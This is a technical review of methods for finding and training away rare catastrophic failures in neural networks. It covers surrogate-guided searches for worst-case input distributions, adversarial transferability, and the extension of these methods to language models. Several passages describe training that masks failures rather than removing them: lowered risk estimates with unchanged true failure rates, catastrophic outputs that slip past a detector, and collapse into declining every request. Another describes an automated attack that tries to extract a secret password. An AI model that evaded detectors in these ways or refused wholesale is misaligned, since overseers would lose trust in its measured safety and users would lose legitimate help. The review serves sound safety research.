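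The bound also depends on the true error on P, which developers can only estimate. If a surrogate that outputs 0 or 1 makes no mistakes on 10,000 test inputs, its error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. That is a root-mean-square error of 0.017, and at a mean shift of 2 the bound still allows a gap of 13 percentage points. At the distances a search is likely to cover, developers therefore have to rely mostly on experiments to find out whether worst cases transfer.

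### Surrogates fitted to the original

*Robust DNN Surrogate Models with Uncertainty Quantification via Adversarial Training* directly examined how a surrogate's error grows in unfavourable directions. The surrogates were convolutional networks that imitated a simulator of a bent plate. The input was the material's stiffness at each point of a 64 × 64 grid, and the output was either the plate's displacement or its internal stress. The researchers altered 1,000 test inputs slightly, in the direction that would most increase the network's error according to its gradient, and reran the simulator to get the correct outputs.

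The mean squared error rose from 112 to 1,806 for displacement and from 856 to 7,813 for stress. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so a developer who tested this surrogate with random noise would have judged it reliable. The researchers also tried 100 random directions around each of 50 inputs. At every size of change except the smallest, the average error in the gradient direction, on a logarithmic scale, was higher than the largest error in any random direction.

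This test was harsher than a search for catastrophes because it used the correct output at the starting point to choose directions that increase the error. A catastrophe search uses only the prediction to choose directions, and raises the error only as a side effect.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning driven framework for optimization of polycrystalline microstructures*, came much closer to searching over distributions. They wanted copper that resists breaking apart internally under impact. Each candidate design consisted of five numbers, including the mean and standard deviation of the grain size, that described a distribution of microstructures. A neural network trained on 640 simulations predicted the strength of 100 random microstructures from each design, and the search adjusted the five numbers to raise the average predicted strength.

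The researchers then ran the original simulator on 100 microstructures from each of two winning designs. The surrogate had predicted average strengths of 2.07 and 1.69 gigapascals, and the simulator gave 2.01 and 1.67. These errors of 3.0% and 1.2% were much smaller than the 29% and 11% improvements from the search. Both predictions were too high, which is consistent with the optimiser's curse, but two cases are weak evidence for it.

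This is encouraging evidence that an optimum over distribution parameters can transfer, but the conditions favoured transfer. The search had five variables, stayed within the ranges that the training data covered, and maximised the average of a smooth quantity. A catastrophe rate, by contrast, depends on rare inputs and a threshold. Alfadly and colleagues' Gaussian attacks, found on a linearised copy of the network, also worked on the original network, but those failures were easy to find.

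### Predictors trained on weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on rare failures. It tested two kinds of simulated agent trained by trial and error. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. The input x was the shape of the track for the driver and the starting pose for the humanoid. In the median case, the fully trained driver crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, and the humanoid fell about once in 110,000.

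The surrogate was a network that predicted the probability of failure from the starting conditions. Learning this from the final humanoid agent would have required far more episodes than the 300,000 used to train that agent. The researchers instead used records from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often, and gave the surrogate, as an extra input, how far training had progressed in each case.

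Uesato and colleagues note that the input with the highest predicted risk is not guaranteed to be dangerous. They therefore drew a batch of starting conditions from P, ran the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with a new batch until the agent failed.

| Agent | Episodes to find a failure by random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
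| Driver | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

These medians over five agents of each kind imply that roughly one in five selected tracks and one in 33 selected poses led to failure. Most of the humanoid's supposed worst cases therefore did not cause failure, but the selected distribution still produced failures thousands of times more often than P.

In the same experiment, the researchers also reran the exact starting conditions on which earlier agents had failed. For the humanoid, finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, and for one of the five agents none of these conditions caused a failure. The final agent had learned to handle most of the old failures, but the predictor was still useful because it had learned which kinds of pose were difficult.

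Choosing the best input from a batch also limits the surrogate's errors. With n inputs per batch, no input becomes more than n times as common as under P, and the factor in the bound is about √(n/2). For n = 1,000, the factor is about 22 and the KL divergence is 5.9 nats. A mean shift with the same divergence has a factor of about 370. But the method can only select inputs that P produces, so it would need impractically large batches to find a failure with a probability of one in a trillion.

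The researchers also used the predictor to estimate the failure rate on P. They sampled inputs with high predicted risk more often and corrected for this with importance weights. To come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid instead of 510,000, and 750 for the driver instead of 11,000. If the predictor had rated a large share of the failures as very safe, these estimates would have been erratic, because each such failure would have carried a very large weight.

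This approach depends on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one. That is plausible for failures of balance and steering, but less plausible for a failure that requires a capability the model acquires only late in training, since earlier versions would not fail that way.

### Separately trained networks

Researchers in computer security have also tested transfer, using separately trained models as surrogates. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained models to recognise handwritten digits, altered images until one model misclassified them, and then tested the other models on the same altered images.

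When both models were logistic regressions, which are close to linear, more than 94% of the altered images transferred. Between neural networks trained on separate sets of 10,000 images, at least 49% did. In a test that mixed model types, the neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the altered images, depending on the model used to make them. A surrogate that works very differently from the target may therefore be unreliable for finding the target's worst cases, which is a concern for polynomial surrogates of deep networks.

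Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, gave the surrogate and the targets the same design and training data, so that only their random initial weights differed. They made 100,000 altered digits on one surrogate and tested them on 100 target networks. On average, an altered digit fooled only 8% of the targets. For colour photographs of objects, with larger networks, the average was 36%.

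The size of the changes probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Papernot and colleagues altered pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Katzir and Elovici used images that only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary. The original model can still classify such images correctly if its boundary is slightly different. A Gaussian search should do better, because the average prediction over a distribution of inputs is highest when much of the distribution lies well inside the predicted failure region.

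Katzir and Elovici also compared two surrogates that differed only in their initial weights. They used each to make a matching set of altered photographs, then checked whether the two photographs in each pair had the same effect on each target. After they excluded cases that fooled no target, the effect was the same in only 27% of the rest. When they counted a success only if the target gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate, the figure was 14%. A result from a single surrogate may therefore depend largely on its initial weights.

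They conclude that transfer is too unpredictable for an attacker who can't risk a failed attempt. Developers searching their own model are in a better position because they can run it as often as their budget allows, and they don't need any particular input to fail if enough inputs from D* do.

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* attributes poor transfer to searches that drift away from natural images. Different networks tend to have similar decision boundaries near real images, but nothing in training makes their boundaries match far from real images. The method simplifies each image before passing it to the surrogate, for example by resizing it or removing noise, which suppresses changes that depend on fine, unnatural detail. This improved ten existing attacks on a range of target networks. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the method also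 averages over several variants of the surrogate. A Gaussian search has the same weakness, since most samples from a Gaussian fitted to photographs don't look like photographs.

### Searching the original directly

Worst cases don't need to transfer if the search can run on the target model itself. In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on 120 neural operators, networks that predict the solutions of physical equations. Part of each network ran on simulated optical hardware with 32 adjustable settings, such as the alignment of a lens, and each setting could lie anywhere within a tolerance. The researchers compared the worst of many random combinations of settings with one that a targeted search found.

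In all 120 models, the searched combination gave a larger error than any of 1,000 random ones, by a factor of 1.06 to 2.71. The search chose its combination on 64 test cases and the researchers measured the error on others, so the larger error wasn't specific to the cases used for searching. Random testing also did worse with the same budget. In 24 models, the searched error was 1.21 to 2.26 times that of the combination chosen from 16,256 random ones.

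A more revealing control used random combinations with every setting at one extreme of its tolerance. In 8 of the 24 models, these combinations came within 10% of the error found by the search, using the same budget as the search. In those models, most of the benefit came from going to the edge of the allowed set, and the search added little.

Even without a separate surrogate, some results depended on details of the simulation. The search used one fixed draw of the hardware's random manufacturing errors. When the researchers repeated the main comparison with 20 fresh draws for the combination the search had found, that combination no longer had a larger error than the worst of 200 random devices in 4 of the 120 models. They also used the network's local slopes, a simple linear surrogate, to predict the error found by the search. The predictions ranged from 0.27 to 1.79 times the actual value.

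Roy and colleagues' results therefore support one part of the method, the idea that a targeted search can find bad conditions that random testing misses. However, they measured how large errors can become under fixed settings, not the catastrophe rate over a distribution. Their study also provides no evidence that a surrogate could have guided the search equally well.

### How to test for transfer

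To test whether the surrogate was useful, the failure rate on D* must be compared with the rate on a control distribution equally far from P. Many networks fail more often on any unusual input, so a high failure rate on D* might only reflect its distance from P.

When P is the standard Gaussian, there is an easy way to build one. Take D* = N(μ, Σ) and rotate the whole cloud about the centre of P by a random rotation R, which gives N(Rμ, RΣRᵀ). Because P is round, the rotated cloud has exactly the same KL divergence from P, and the same χ² divergence too. The test then runs as follows:

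1. Fit a surrogate, run the search, and fix D* and its predicted rate before running the target model on D*.
2. Draw new inputs from D*, run the target model and the detector on them, and record the failure rate.
3. Do the same with an equal number of inputs from P and from each of, say, 20 random rotations of D*.
4. Repeat the procedure with surrogates that have different initial weights, training samples and designs.

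If the surrogate carried no information about the target model, D* would be equally likely to have any rank among the 21 clouds, so it would have the highest failure rate less than 5% of the time. If developers intend to rely on the predicted failure rate, the observed rate on D* should also be close to it. For example, if the surrogate predicts 5% and none of 1,000 inputs from D* fails, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the prediction is clearly wrong.

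A random rotation of D* is an easy control to beat in high dimensions. With 784 inputs, it nearly always points D* in a direction almost unrelated to any particular failure. A harder control is to shuffle the outcomes f among the training inputs, fit a surrogate to the shuffled data, and run the same search on that surrogate. The resulting distribution is selected the same way but contains no information about which inputs fail.

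The comparison with P matters because targets also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, defines an attack's success rate as the target's misclassification rate on the altered images, which can include images the target would have misclassified anyway. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target originally classified correctly. It also reports separate results for attackers whose surrogates have neither the target's exact basic network nor its complete set of manipulated training images. Developers testing their own model have no reason to exclude surrogates that similar to the target, but they can't expect a transfer rate measured with those surrogates to apply to a less similar one.

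Repeating the test with different surrogates matters just as much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that testing with a single surrogate, a common practice, can overestimate transfer, because the choice of surrogate alone can produce a high success rate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, covered 3,500 combinations of data set, size of change, surrogate, target and attack method, but each target came from the same design family as its surrogate. None of the experiments described above applied the full test, with controls at equal divergence, to a Gaussian found by searching a surrogate for rare failures.

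### Making transfer more likely

The simplest remedy is an ensemble, a group of surrogates whose predictions are averaged. If K surrogates each have errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With ρ = 0.3 and K = 10, the typical error falls to 61% of its original size. Adding more surrogates cannot reduce it below 55%, because the shared part of the error remains.

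Some evidence suggests that the unshared part is large. In the plate experiments, the directions that raised one network's error left another's near its normal level, and Katzir and Elovici's paired surrogates often disagreed. An ensemble should therefore remove many false alarms, but it helps less with missed failures. If a catastrophe never occurs in the data from P, every surrogate trained on that data may wrongly predict that the region containing it is safe.

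Refitting on D* deals with false alarms more directly. Suppose developers draw half of the new training data from P and half from D*, and call the combined distribution Q. No input is more than twice as common under D* as under Q, so the factor in the bound is at most √2, however wide D* is. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 on Q then limits the gap on D* to about 0.07. Even if the original model fails on none of the inputs from D*, they train the new surrogate to predict that the region is safe, so the next search goes elsewhere.

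The search can also move in stages. Shifting the mean by 3 in one move has a factor of 90, while six moves of 0.5, with the surrogate refit on the current distribution after each, have a factor of only 1.13 per move. Each refit requires new runs of the target model, and the surrogate must remain accurate on the current distribution at every stage.

Another option is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, so that the search maximises

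E over x ∼ D of [g(x) − c·s(x)]

where s(x) is the surrogate's own estimate of its error and c sets the strength of the penalty. A Gaussian process provides s(x) directly, and in an ensemble it can be the disagreement between members. With c = 1, a region with a predicted rate of 4% and an uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points beats one with a predicted rate of 5% and an uncertainty of 2.

A penalty on the surrogate's uncertainty makes it more likely that D* transfers, but it also keeps the search away from uncertain regions, which may be where unknown failures lie. The predictor that Uesato and colleagues used for their humanoid instead gave higher failure probabilities to inputs unlike its training data. When developers can run the target model on many candidates, a bonus for uncertainty seems better, because a false alarm wastes only a few runs. A penalty makes more sense when they are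 about to train on D* and want to be confident that its failures are real.

Developers can also train the surrogate to be less sensitive. In the plate experiments, researchers retrained their networks to give nearly the same output when an input moved slightly in its most sensitive direction. The mean squared error in the worst direction was then less than 18% above its normal level, and average accuracy improved slightly. To avoid extra simulator runs, the researchers assumed that the correct output barely changes after such a small move. This assumption is reasonable for a bent plate, but near a catastrophe threshold a small move can change the true outcome from 0 to 1, and this training would teach the surrogate to ignore that change.

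Limiting how far D* may move gives the most direct control, but it greatly weakens the search. In the example with a threshold at 5, a search could replace the 2-nat KL limit with a limit of 7.4 on the factor √(1 + χ²), the value for a mean shift of 2. The best Gaussian it could find would have a catastrophe rate of about 0.17%, compared with 4.8% under the KL limit. The stricter limit rules out most of the widening that made the search effective.

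Gupta and colleagues used a softer limit, which the search was allowed to cross. They measured how far each candidate's microstructures lay from the training data, using the surrogate's internal features and a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. They set the threshold at 0.55 because every test design below that value had a prediction error under 7%. The method flagged any design above the threshold so that the researchers could check it with the simulator first. When they widened the allowed ranges and set a target that no design could meet, all five searches ended above the threshold, with values between 0.76 and 0.96. Flagging designs this way takes little computation, but the threshold's reliability depends on the test designs used to set it. If those designs include no catastrophes, they can't show how far the surrogate can be trusted near one.

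## What happens when the target model is trained on the distributions found?

Once developers have a distribution D* on which the target model really does fail, they can train the model to fail less often on it. If θ stands for the target model's weights, the aim is to minimise

L(θ) + λ · E over x ∼ D* of [f(x)]

L(θ) is the task loss, the model's average error on ordinary data, and λ sets how heavily catastrophes count against it. The worst distribution changes as the weights do, so training has to alternate with the search:

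```
repeat for each round:
    fit the surrogate to the current target model
    search the surrogate for D*, and add D* to a list
    repeat for many small steps:
        T = task loss on ordinary data
        R = catastrophe rate on the listed distributions
        move θ a small step downhill on T + λR
    measure the rate with an estimator that training never used
```

The inner steps treat D* as fixed, even though it depends on θ. This is valid if D* is the worst allowed distribution, because a slight shift away from a maximum hardly changes the rate. The general result is Danskin's theorem, and *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng et al., 2020) proves a version of it for distributions. A search that stops short of the worst distribution doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the procedure still worked in the paper's experiments.

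### Two ways to lower the rate

Developers can obtain R by drawing inputs from D*, running the target model and the detector, and penalising the catastrophes. The detector's output jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful gradient for updating the model's weights. If there is a smooth danger score, developers can differentiate that instead. If the model chooses its outputs at random, they can make the outputs that led to catastrophes less likely. They can also supply a safe output for each failing input and train the model to imitate it.

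Training on sampled inputs works as long as the samples keep including failures. At a catastrophe rate of 5%, a batch of 100 inputs contains about five failures. Once training has cut the rate to one in 10,000, 99% of batches contain none. If the rate is far below one in a million, even a run of 10,000 batches, or one million inputs, will probably contain no failures, so it is unlikely to reduce the rate further.

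That limit applies to D*, where failures are much more common than on the reference distribution P. In the earlier example with a threshold at 5, the best Gaussian within 2 nats had a catastrophe rate of 4.8%, against 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ on P. If training cut the rate on D* to one in a million and removed failures evenly across the failing region, the rate on P would be about six in a trillion. This much lower rate on P is the main reason to train on D*. However, training may not remove failures evenly, and those close to the threshold make up a larger share of failures on P than on D*.

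The alternative is to differentiate the computed catastrophe rate with respect to the weights. Suppose the danger score is x + b, where x is a standard Gaussian and b is an adjustable weight that starts at 0. If a catastrophe is a score above 5, the rate is Φ(b − 5), and lowering b by 0.1 cuts it by 41%. The derivative of this formula shows that b should be lowered, while sampling from P would take about 3.5 million inputs to produce one catastrophe.

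Computed training needs a surrogate that calculates its prediction from the target model's weights, as moment and cumulant propagation do. A Gaussian process or a distilled student doesn't work, because it is a separate function fitted to the target model's outputs, so the gradient of its predicted rate with respect to θ is zero. Such a surrogate can still be used to choose D*, but the training has to use samples. Computed training also needs a detector that can be written as a formula. This rules out a detector made of several language models discussing an output, unless the calculation can cover those models too.

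Severe failures are another reason to prefer computing the rate. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during an evaluation. An agent with access to real tools could do damage while developers sample its mistakes.

### Why the task loss has to stay

Without the task loss, the best engineering assistant is one that never suggests anything. Its catastrophe rate is zero on every distribution.

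Training can also produce a model that declines every request if the task loss is included but has too little weight. Suppose a useful model has a task loss near 0, a model that declines every request has a task loss of 1, and the catastrophe rate on D* is 5%. With λ = 100, the catastrophe penalty starts at 100 × 0.05 = 5, so declining everything reduces the total loss from about 5 to 1. Declining only the dangerous requests would reduce it further, but training might reach blanket refusal first.

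Some loss of ordinary performance is normal even with a sensible λ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes adversarial training as overly conservative and proposes training models to withstand most altered inputs instead of the worst one. Training on a spread-out D* is a similar compromise, since no single input dominates the average.

The term that protects ordinary behaviour also has to cover the right part of the model's output. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned language models with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. In their first runs on real user prompts, they applied the penalty to the first token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generated. For these models that token only opened a block of private reasoning, and the visible replies collapsed. When they applied the penalty to the first token of the reply instead and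 also made the training gentler, the models still answered normally.

### Training against distributions of altered images

Dong and colleagues ran the alternating procedure on image classifiers, and believed they were the first to train robust models by learning the distributions of harmful changes. They gave each training image x its own distribution of small changes δ:

δ = ε · tanh(u), with u ∼ N(μ, Σ) and Σ diagonal

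Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε, which was 8/255 of the full range. An ordinary Gaussian would not limit the change this way. A diagonal Σ keeps the calculation manageable but cannot represent correlations between dimensions.

The search increased the sum of the classifier's average loss and a small multiple of the distribution's entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. The entropy term keeps the distribution from shrinking to a single altered image. The search used no surrogate and differentiated through the target classifier itself. For every image in every batch, it took seven gradient steps on μ and Σ, with five random changes per step. Training this way took roughly five times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

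They compared the result with other kinds of training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column of the table counts a photograph only if the classifier got it right under every attack they tried.

| Trained against | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Accuracy under all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.81% | 12.05% | 0.00% |
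| A one-step attack | 93.80% | 79.86% | 0.01% |
| A multi-step attack | 86.91% | 58.30% | 48.26% |
| Learned distributions | 86.89% | 60.41% | 50.56% |

Training on the learned distributions gave 2.3 percentage points higher accuracy under attack than the standard method, which trains against a multi-step attack, with almost no difference in ordinary accuracy. The gain was 2.6 and 2.2 points on two other image datasets. It shrank with a larger network and a better-tuned version of the standard method, where accuracy under a 100-step attack rose from 54.2% to 55.0%.

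The improvement probably came from the variety of the samples. The learned distributions were barely stronger than a 20-step attack on the same classifier, leaving accuracy at 49.97% instead of 50.03%. But the average distance between their samples was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for repeated runs of the multi-step attack. Giving the entropy term more weight also made the classifier more robust, up to a point.

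This is good evidence that developers can train a network against a distribution that keeps changing without training breaking down. It is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, because even the best classifier in the table failed on almost half the photographs when attacked.

### Training on a computed average

Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, trained small networks on computed averages. They described each class of inputs by its mean and covariance, carried these through the network, and adjusted the weights to lower the resulting loss. The approach suits squared error, because the average squared error for a target y depends only on the output's mean and variance:

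E[(output − y)²] = (mean − y)² + variance

They applied it to handwritten digits and to a version of XOR, a standard puzzle in which you need both inputs to determine the class.

They also built a data set in which only third-order and higher statistics distinguished the classes. A simple example has three inputs, each +1 or −1, whose product is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. In both classes, every input has mean 0 and every pair has covariance 0, so the same Gaussian describes both. If a catastrophe depended on such a pattern in real data, fitting a Gaussian to the data would erase the pattern before training began.

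*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tested computed training against stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small random batches. The researchers call their version mechanistic distillation. A student network with hidden layers of width 8 learned to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with four hidden layers. To compute the imitation error, they treated teacher and student as two halves of one network that received the same input twice. Covariance propagation gave the means and covariances of all the outputs, and for a teacher output A and a student output B,

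E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

They trained the student for 256 steps with each method. Stochastic gradient descent used batches of 36 inputs so that steps of each method took a similar amount of computation. Computed training worked, but it was slightly less efficient than stochastic gradient descent.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. The first is that their estimates have good guarantees only for random networks, and a partly trained student is no longer random. The second is that a computed gradient, though free of noise, can be wrong in the same direction at every step, so its errors accumulate. The noise in a sampled gradient differs from step to step and partly cancels. Over 256 steps, random errors of size 1 add up to about 16, while a constant error of only 0.1 adds up to 25.6.

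This comparison favoured sampling, because the imitation error was an ordinary average that 36 inputs can estimate fairly well. The researchers expect computed training to have a large advantage when rare events dominate the loss, because stochastic gradient descent might never sample those events. Their estimates of small probabilities on random networks give some support for this, but they haven't yet used computed training to make a network avoid a rare event.

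### Making the worst case predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models on an estimate of rare risk, but extrapolated it from the model's own scores. Their starting point was a forecasting method from 2025 by Jones and colleagues. Give every evaluation prompt a risk score that rises as the model comes closer to failing, and let S(τ) be the fraction of prompts that score above τ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of S is often nearly a straight line:

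ln S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

Extending the line forecasts the highest score among many more prompts. The forecast can be much too low if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it was too low for all eleven language models the researchers tested.

They responded by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each step, they split a set of prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment set. They then adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the highest scores in the large set.

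In the main language-model test, the model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts came from an automated attack designed to extract it, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained about three. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training directly against the risk did. On the toxic prompts, the version of the method that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of only 3.2.

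These experiments show that training can reshape the tail of a model's risk scores, as it would also need to do in a catastrophe search. But the input distribution was fixed and the rare attacks appeared in the training sets, so the method offers little help with a kind of failure that even the large training sets don't contain.

### One bad direction removed, another left

Training on D* can fix the failure that the search found but leave others in place. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian over two numbers, and the model fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 4.5. The search shifts the mean of the first number by 3, which gives a D* with a catastrophe rate of 15.9%. Training then removes every failure in which the first number exceeds 4.

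The catastrophe rate on D* falls by a factor of about 47,000, to 3.4 in a million. On P it falls by a factor of only about ten, from 35 in a million to 3.4 in a million. The model still fails on 6.7% of inputs from another distribution, which shifts the second number by 3 and is exactly as far from P as D* was. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agents likewise overcame most of their earlier failures but still fell from other poses.

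Another round of searching would find the second direction. If developers then trained only on the new distribution, the first failure could return, which is why the loop keeps a list of the distributions found. The loop can also need many rounds. If a model has 100 equally common kinds of failure and each round removes one, ten rounds reduce the catastrophe rate on P by 10%. Starting each search from several points and training on all the distributions it finds would remove more kinds of failure per round.

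### A lower estimate with the same failure rate

Computed training lowers the estimated catastrophe rate, but the true rate may not change. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on 5% of the inputs from D* and 0 on the rest. The danger score is the unit's output multiplied by a weight v, and the detector fires when the score exceeds 1. The true catastrophe rate is then 5% for any v above 1.

Moment propagation treats the score as a Gaussian with mean 0.05v and standard deviation 0.218v. At v = 2.45, it estimates a failure rate of 5%, which happens to be correct. Training reduces the estimate by lowering v, but v stops falling at 1.1 because the unit is also needed for the task. The estimate is then about 0.004%, but the model still fails on 5% of inputs from D*.

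The table of image classifiers includes a real example, in which a network was trained against the one-step attack. This attack approximates the loss around each image as linear and makes the change that the approximation predicts will increase the loss most, so it in effect searches a crude linear surrogate. Training raised accuracy under that attack from 12% to 80%, but accuracy under all attacks together was only 0.01%. Dong and colleagues attribute such results to gradient masking, in which the network's gradients stop pointing towards its failures although the failures remain.

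Schwarzer and Niekum caused a similar problem on purpose. A forecast that is too low becomes accurate if the model gets worse in the right places. They removed a safeguard that ignores any part of the gradient that would raise a prompt's risk score, and they kept one fixed split of the prompts. The squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Even with the safeguard, lowering one score can raise another because all the scores depend on the same weights, so the researchers measured the actual risk in every experiment.

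### Checking with a second estimator

When the surrogate is a separate function, refitting it each round helps keep the search from returning to failures that training has already removed. Refitting doesn't help in the example with the weight v, because moment propagation already uses the current weights and its error comes from assuming a Gaussian shape.

Developers therefore also need an estimator that plays no part in training, and its errors should have a different cause from those of the estimator used in training. In the example, an estimator that sampled the score's mean and variance and then assumed a Gaussian tail would give the same wrong answer, because the mean and variance are correct. Adding the standard correction for skew would give about 17 in 10,000, which is still far too low but is more than 40 times the original estimate, a clear warning that something is wrong. Running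 the model on 1,000 inputs from D* would produce about 50 failures, showing that both estimates are far too low.

When the rate is too low to measure by plain sampling, the second estimator could use importance sampling with a separately chosen proposal. Developers should also repeat the search after training, from new starting points, and compare the rate it finds with the rate found before training. If they use the second estimator to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, they are selecting for its errors too, and they need a third estimator for the final measurement.

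Schwarzer and Niekum found that training cut the squared error of five held-out forecasting methods by factors of 153 to 632. Their risk score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later in the reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their four-billion-weight models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those the leak came after the first token. The trained models leaked it in none.

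A second estimator of the catastrophe rate can't detect errors in the catastrophe detector, C. Training against C also rewards a model for catastrophic outputs that look safe. ARC proposes adding an anomaly detector, A, which returns 1 when an output passes C for an unusual reason. Training would then minimise the average of max(C, A), and the search would maximise it. Building A would require an explanation of why the model's outputs normally pass C, and nobody yet knows how to produce one for a large network.

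### Experiments on the whole loop

A single arXiv query for papers posted since June 2025 found no experiment that fits a surrogate, searches it for a worst-case Gaussian, trains the target model on the result and repeats. Such an experiment may exist, since the query didn't cover older papers or other sites. ARC's proposal for this loop reports no trial of it.

The closest match in that search was *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), which uses a surrogate for the true distribution of prompts that lead to harmful responses, rather than for the target model. The surrogate is a diffusion model, which generates text by gradually removing noise. Given harmful responses, it generates such prompts, and the target model trains on them.

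The paper's theoretical guarantee depends on the total variation distance between the generated prompts and the true ones, which is the largest difference in the probability they give any event. If the loss lies between −B and B and the distance is at most d, the average losses under the two distributions differ by at most 2Bd. This is reassuring for common failures. But even at a distance of 0.01, the diffusion model could leave out a type of prompt that makes up 1% of the true distribution, so the guarantee wouldn't ensure that training covered rarer types.

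A small trial of the full loop looks feasible. ARC's method already estimates low rates on random networks, and the estimates are differentiable with respect to both the weights and the input distribution. The trial would need a network with a known rare failure, and it should compare the final catastrophe rate with the rate from ordinary adversarial training with the same compute.

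## Can the method be used on language models?

The search moves and stretches a Gaussian over the inputs, but a Gaussian has no direct meaning over text. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which in Wu and Hilton's experiments come from a vocabulary of 48,262. A program can number the tokens, but the numbers are arbitrary. If "cat" is token 310 and "treaty" is token 312, token 311 may have nothing to do with either, so a Gaussian with mean 311 doesn't describe a family of similar texts.

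One substitute is a Gaussian over the model's embeddings or activations. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in Wu and Hilton's models), and later layers turn the embeddings into activations. Both are continuous, so they have means and covariances. The alternative is to drop the Gaussian and optimise a table of probabilities, one for every token at every position. For a 30-token input, this table has about 1.4 million entries, while a full covariance matrix over the embeddings has about 118 million.

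### Turning a Gaussian into text

A sample from a Gaussian over embeddings almost never equals the embedding of a real token, but a fixed rule can convert it to text, for example by choosing the nearest token at each position. Suppose embeddings had one dimension, with "no" at 0 and "yes" at 1. Under a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, the nearest token is "yes" 2.3% of the time. Moving the mean to 0.25 raises this to 15.9%. Each sample still becomes one word or the other, but the probabilities change smoothly with the mean, so a search can follow their gradient.

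The limit on KL divergence still holds after the conversion. Applying the same rule to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them, so a Gaussian within 2 nats of its reference produces a distribution of texts within 2 nats of the distribution of reference texts. But the limit is useful only if the reference texts make sense.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method called RareTrap. It uses a surrogate language model to map a low-dimensional space into token embeddings, which defines an explicit distribution over prompts. It then concentrates its evaluations on prompts that cause increasingly severe behaviour, while tracking how probable those prompts are. The researchers tested RareTrap on ten open-weight models and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With as few as 200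 evaluations, it induced severe resource consumption and estimated how likely that was.

These results suggest that a search over a continuous space can find failures in large language models. But the estimated probability applies to the prompts that the mapping produces, not to the prompts people write. Excessive resource use may also be much easier to trigger than a failure that depends on one specific situation.

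### A Gaussian over activations

ARC's post on tail risk treats the target model and the detector as one network and describes the distribution of activations at each layer in turn. If each distribution is a Gaussian, this is moment propagation. The search then adjusts the mean and covariance at the first layer, which would be the embeddings in a language model.

Nobody has yet made the method work for a full language model. Kuang and Lin's exact formulas don't cover attention. In 2026, ARC still described transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as an extension that other researchers could take on.

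ARC also considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, because it discards information about how earlier layers computed their results. In ARC's example, h is a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. One layer computes h(x) and passes it on together with x. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. But a simple description of the activations can't represent the link between x and h(x), so the approach treats the two results as independent and estimates that they agree half the time. The remedy would be to model all the layers together and identify that two of them perform the same computation.

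### Activations that no text produces

Even a perfect calculation could find a worst case that no text can cause. Prompts form a countable set, meaning that they can in principle be listed one by one. Each prompt produces one set of activations, so the activations that text can produce are also countable. A Gaussian with some spread in every direction gives any countable set a probability of zero.

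*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Under mild assumptions about the model's random initial weights, the probability that any prompt reproduces the steered activations is zero.

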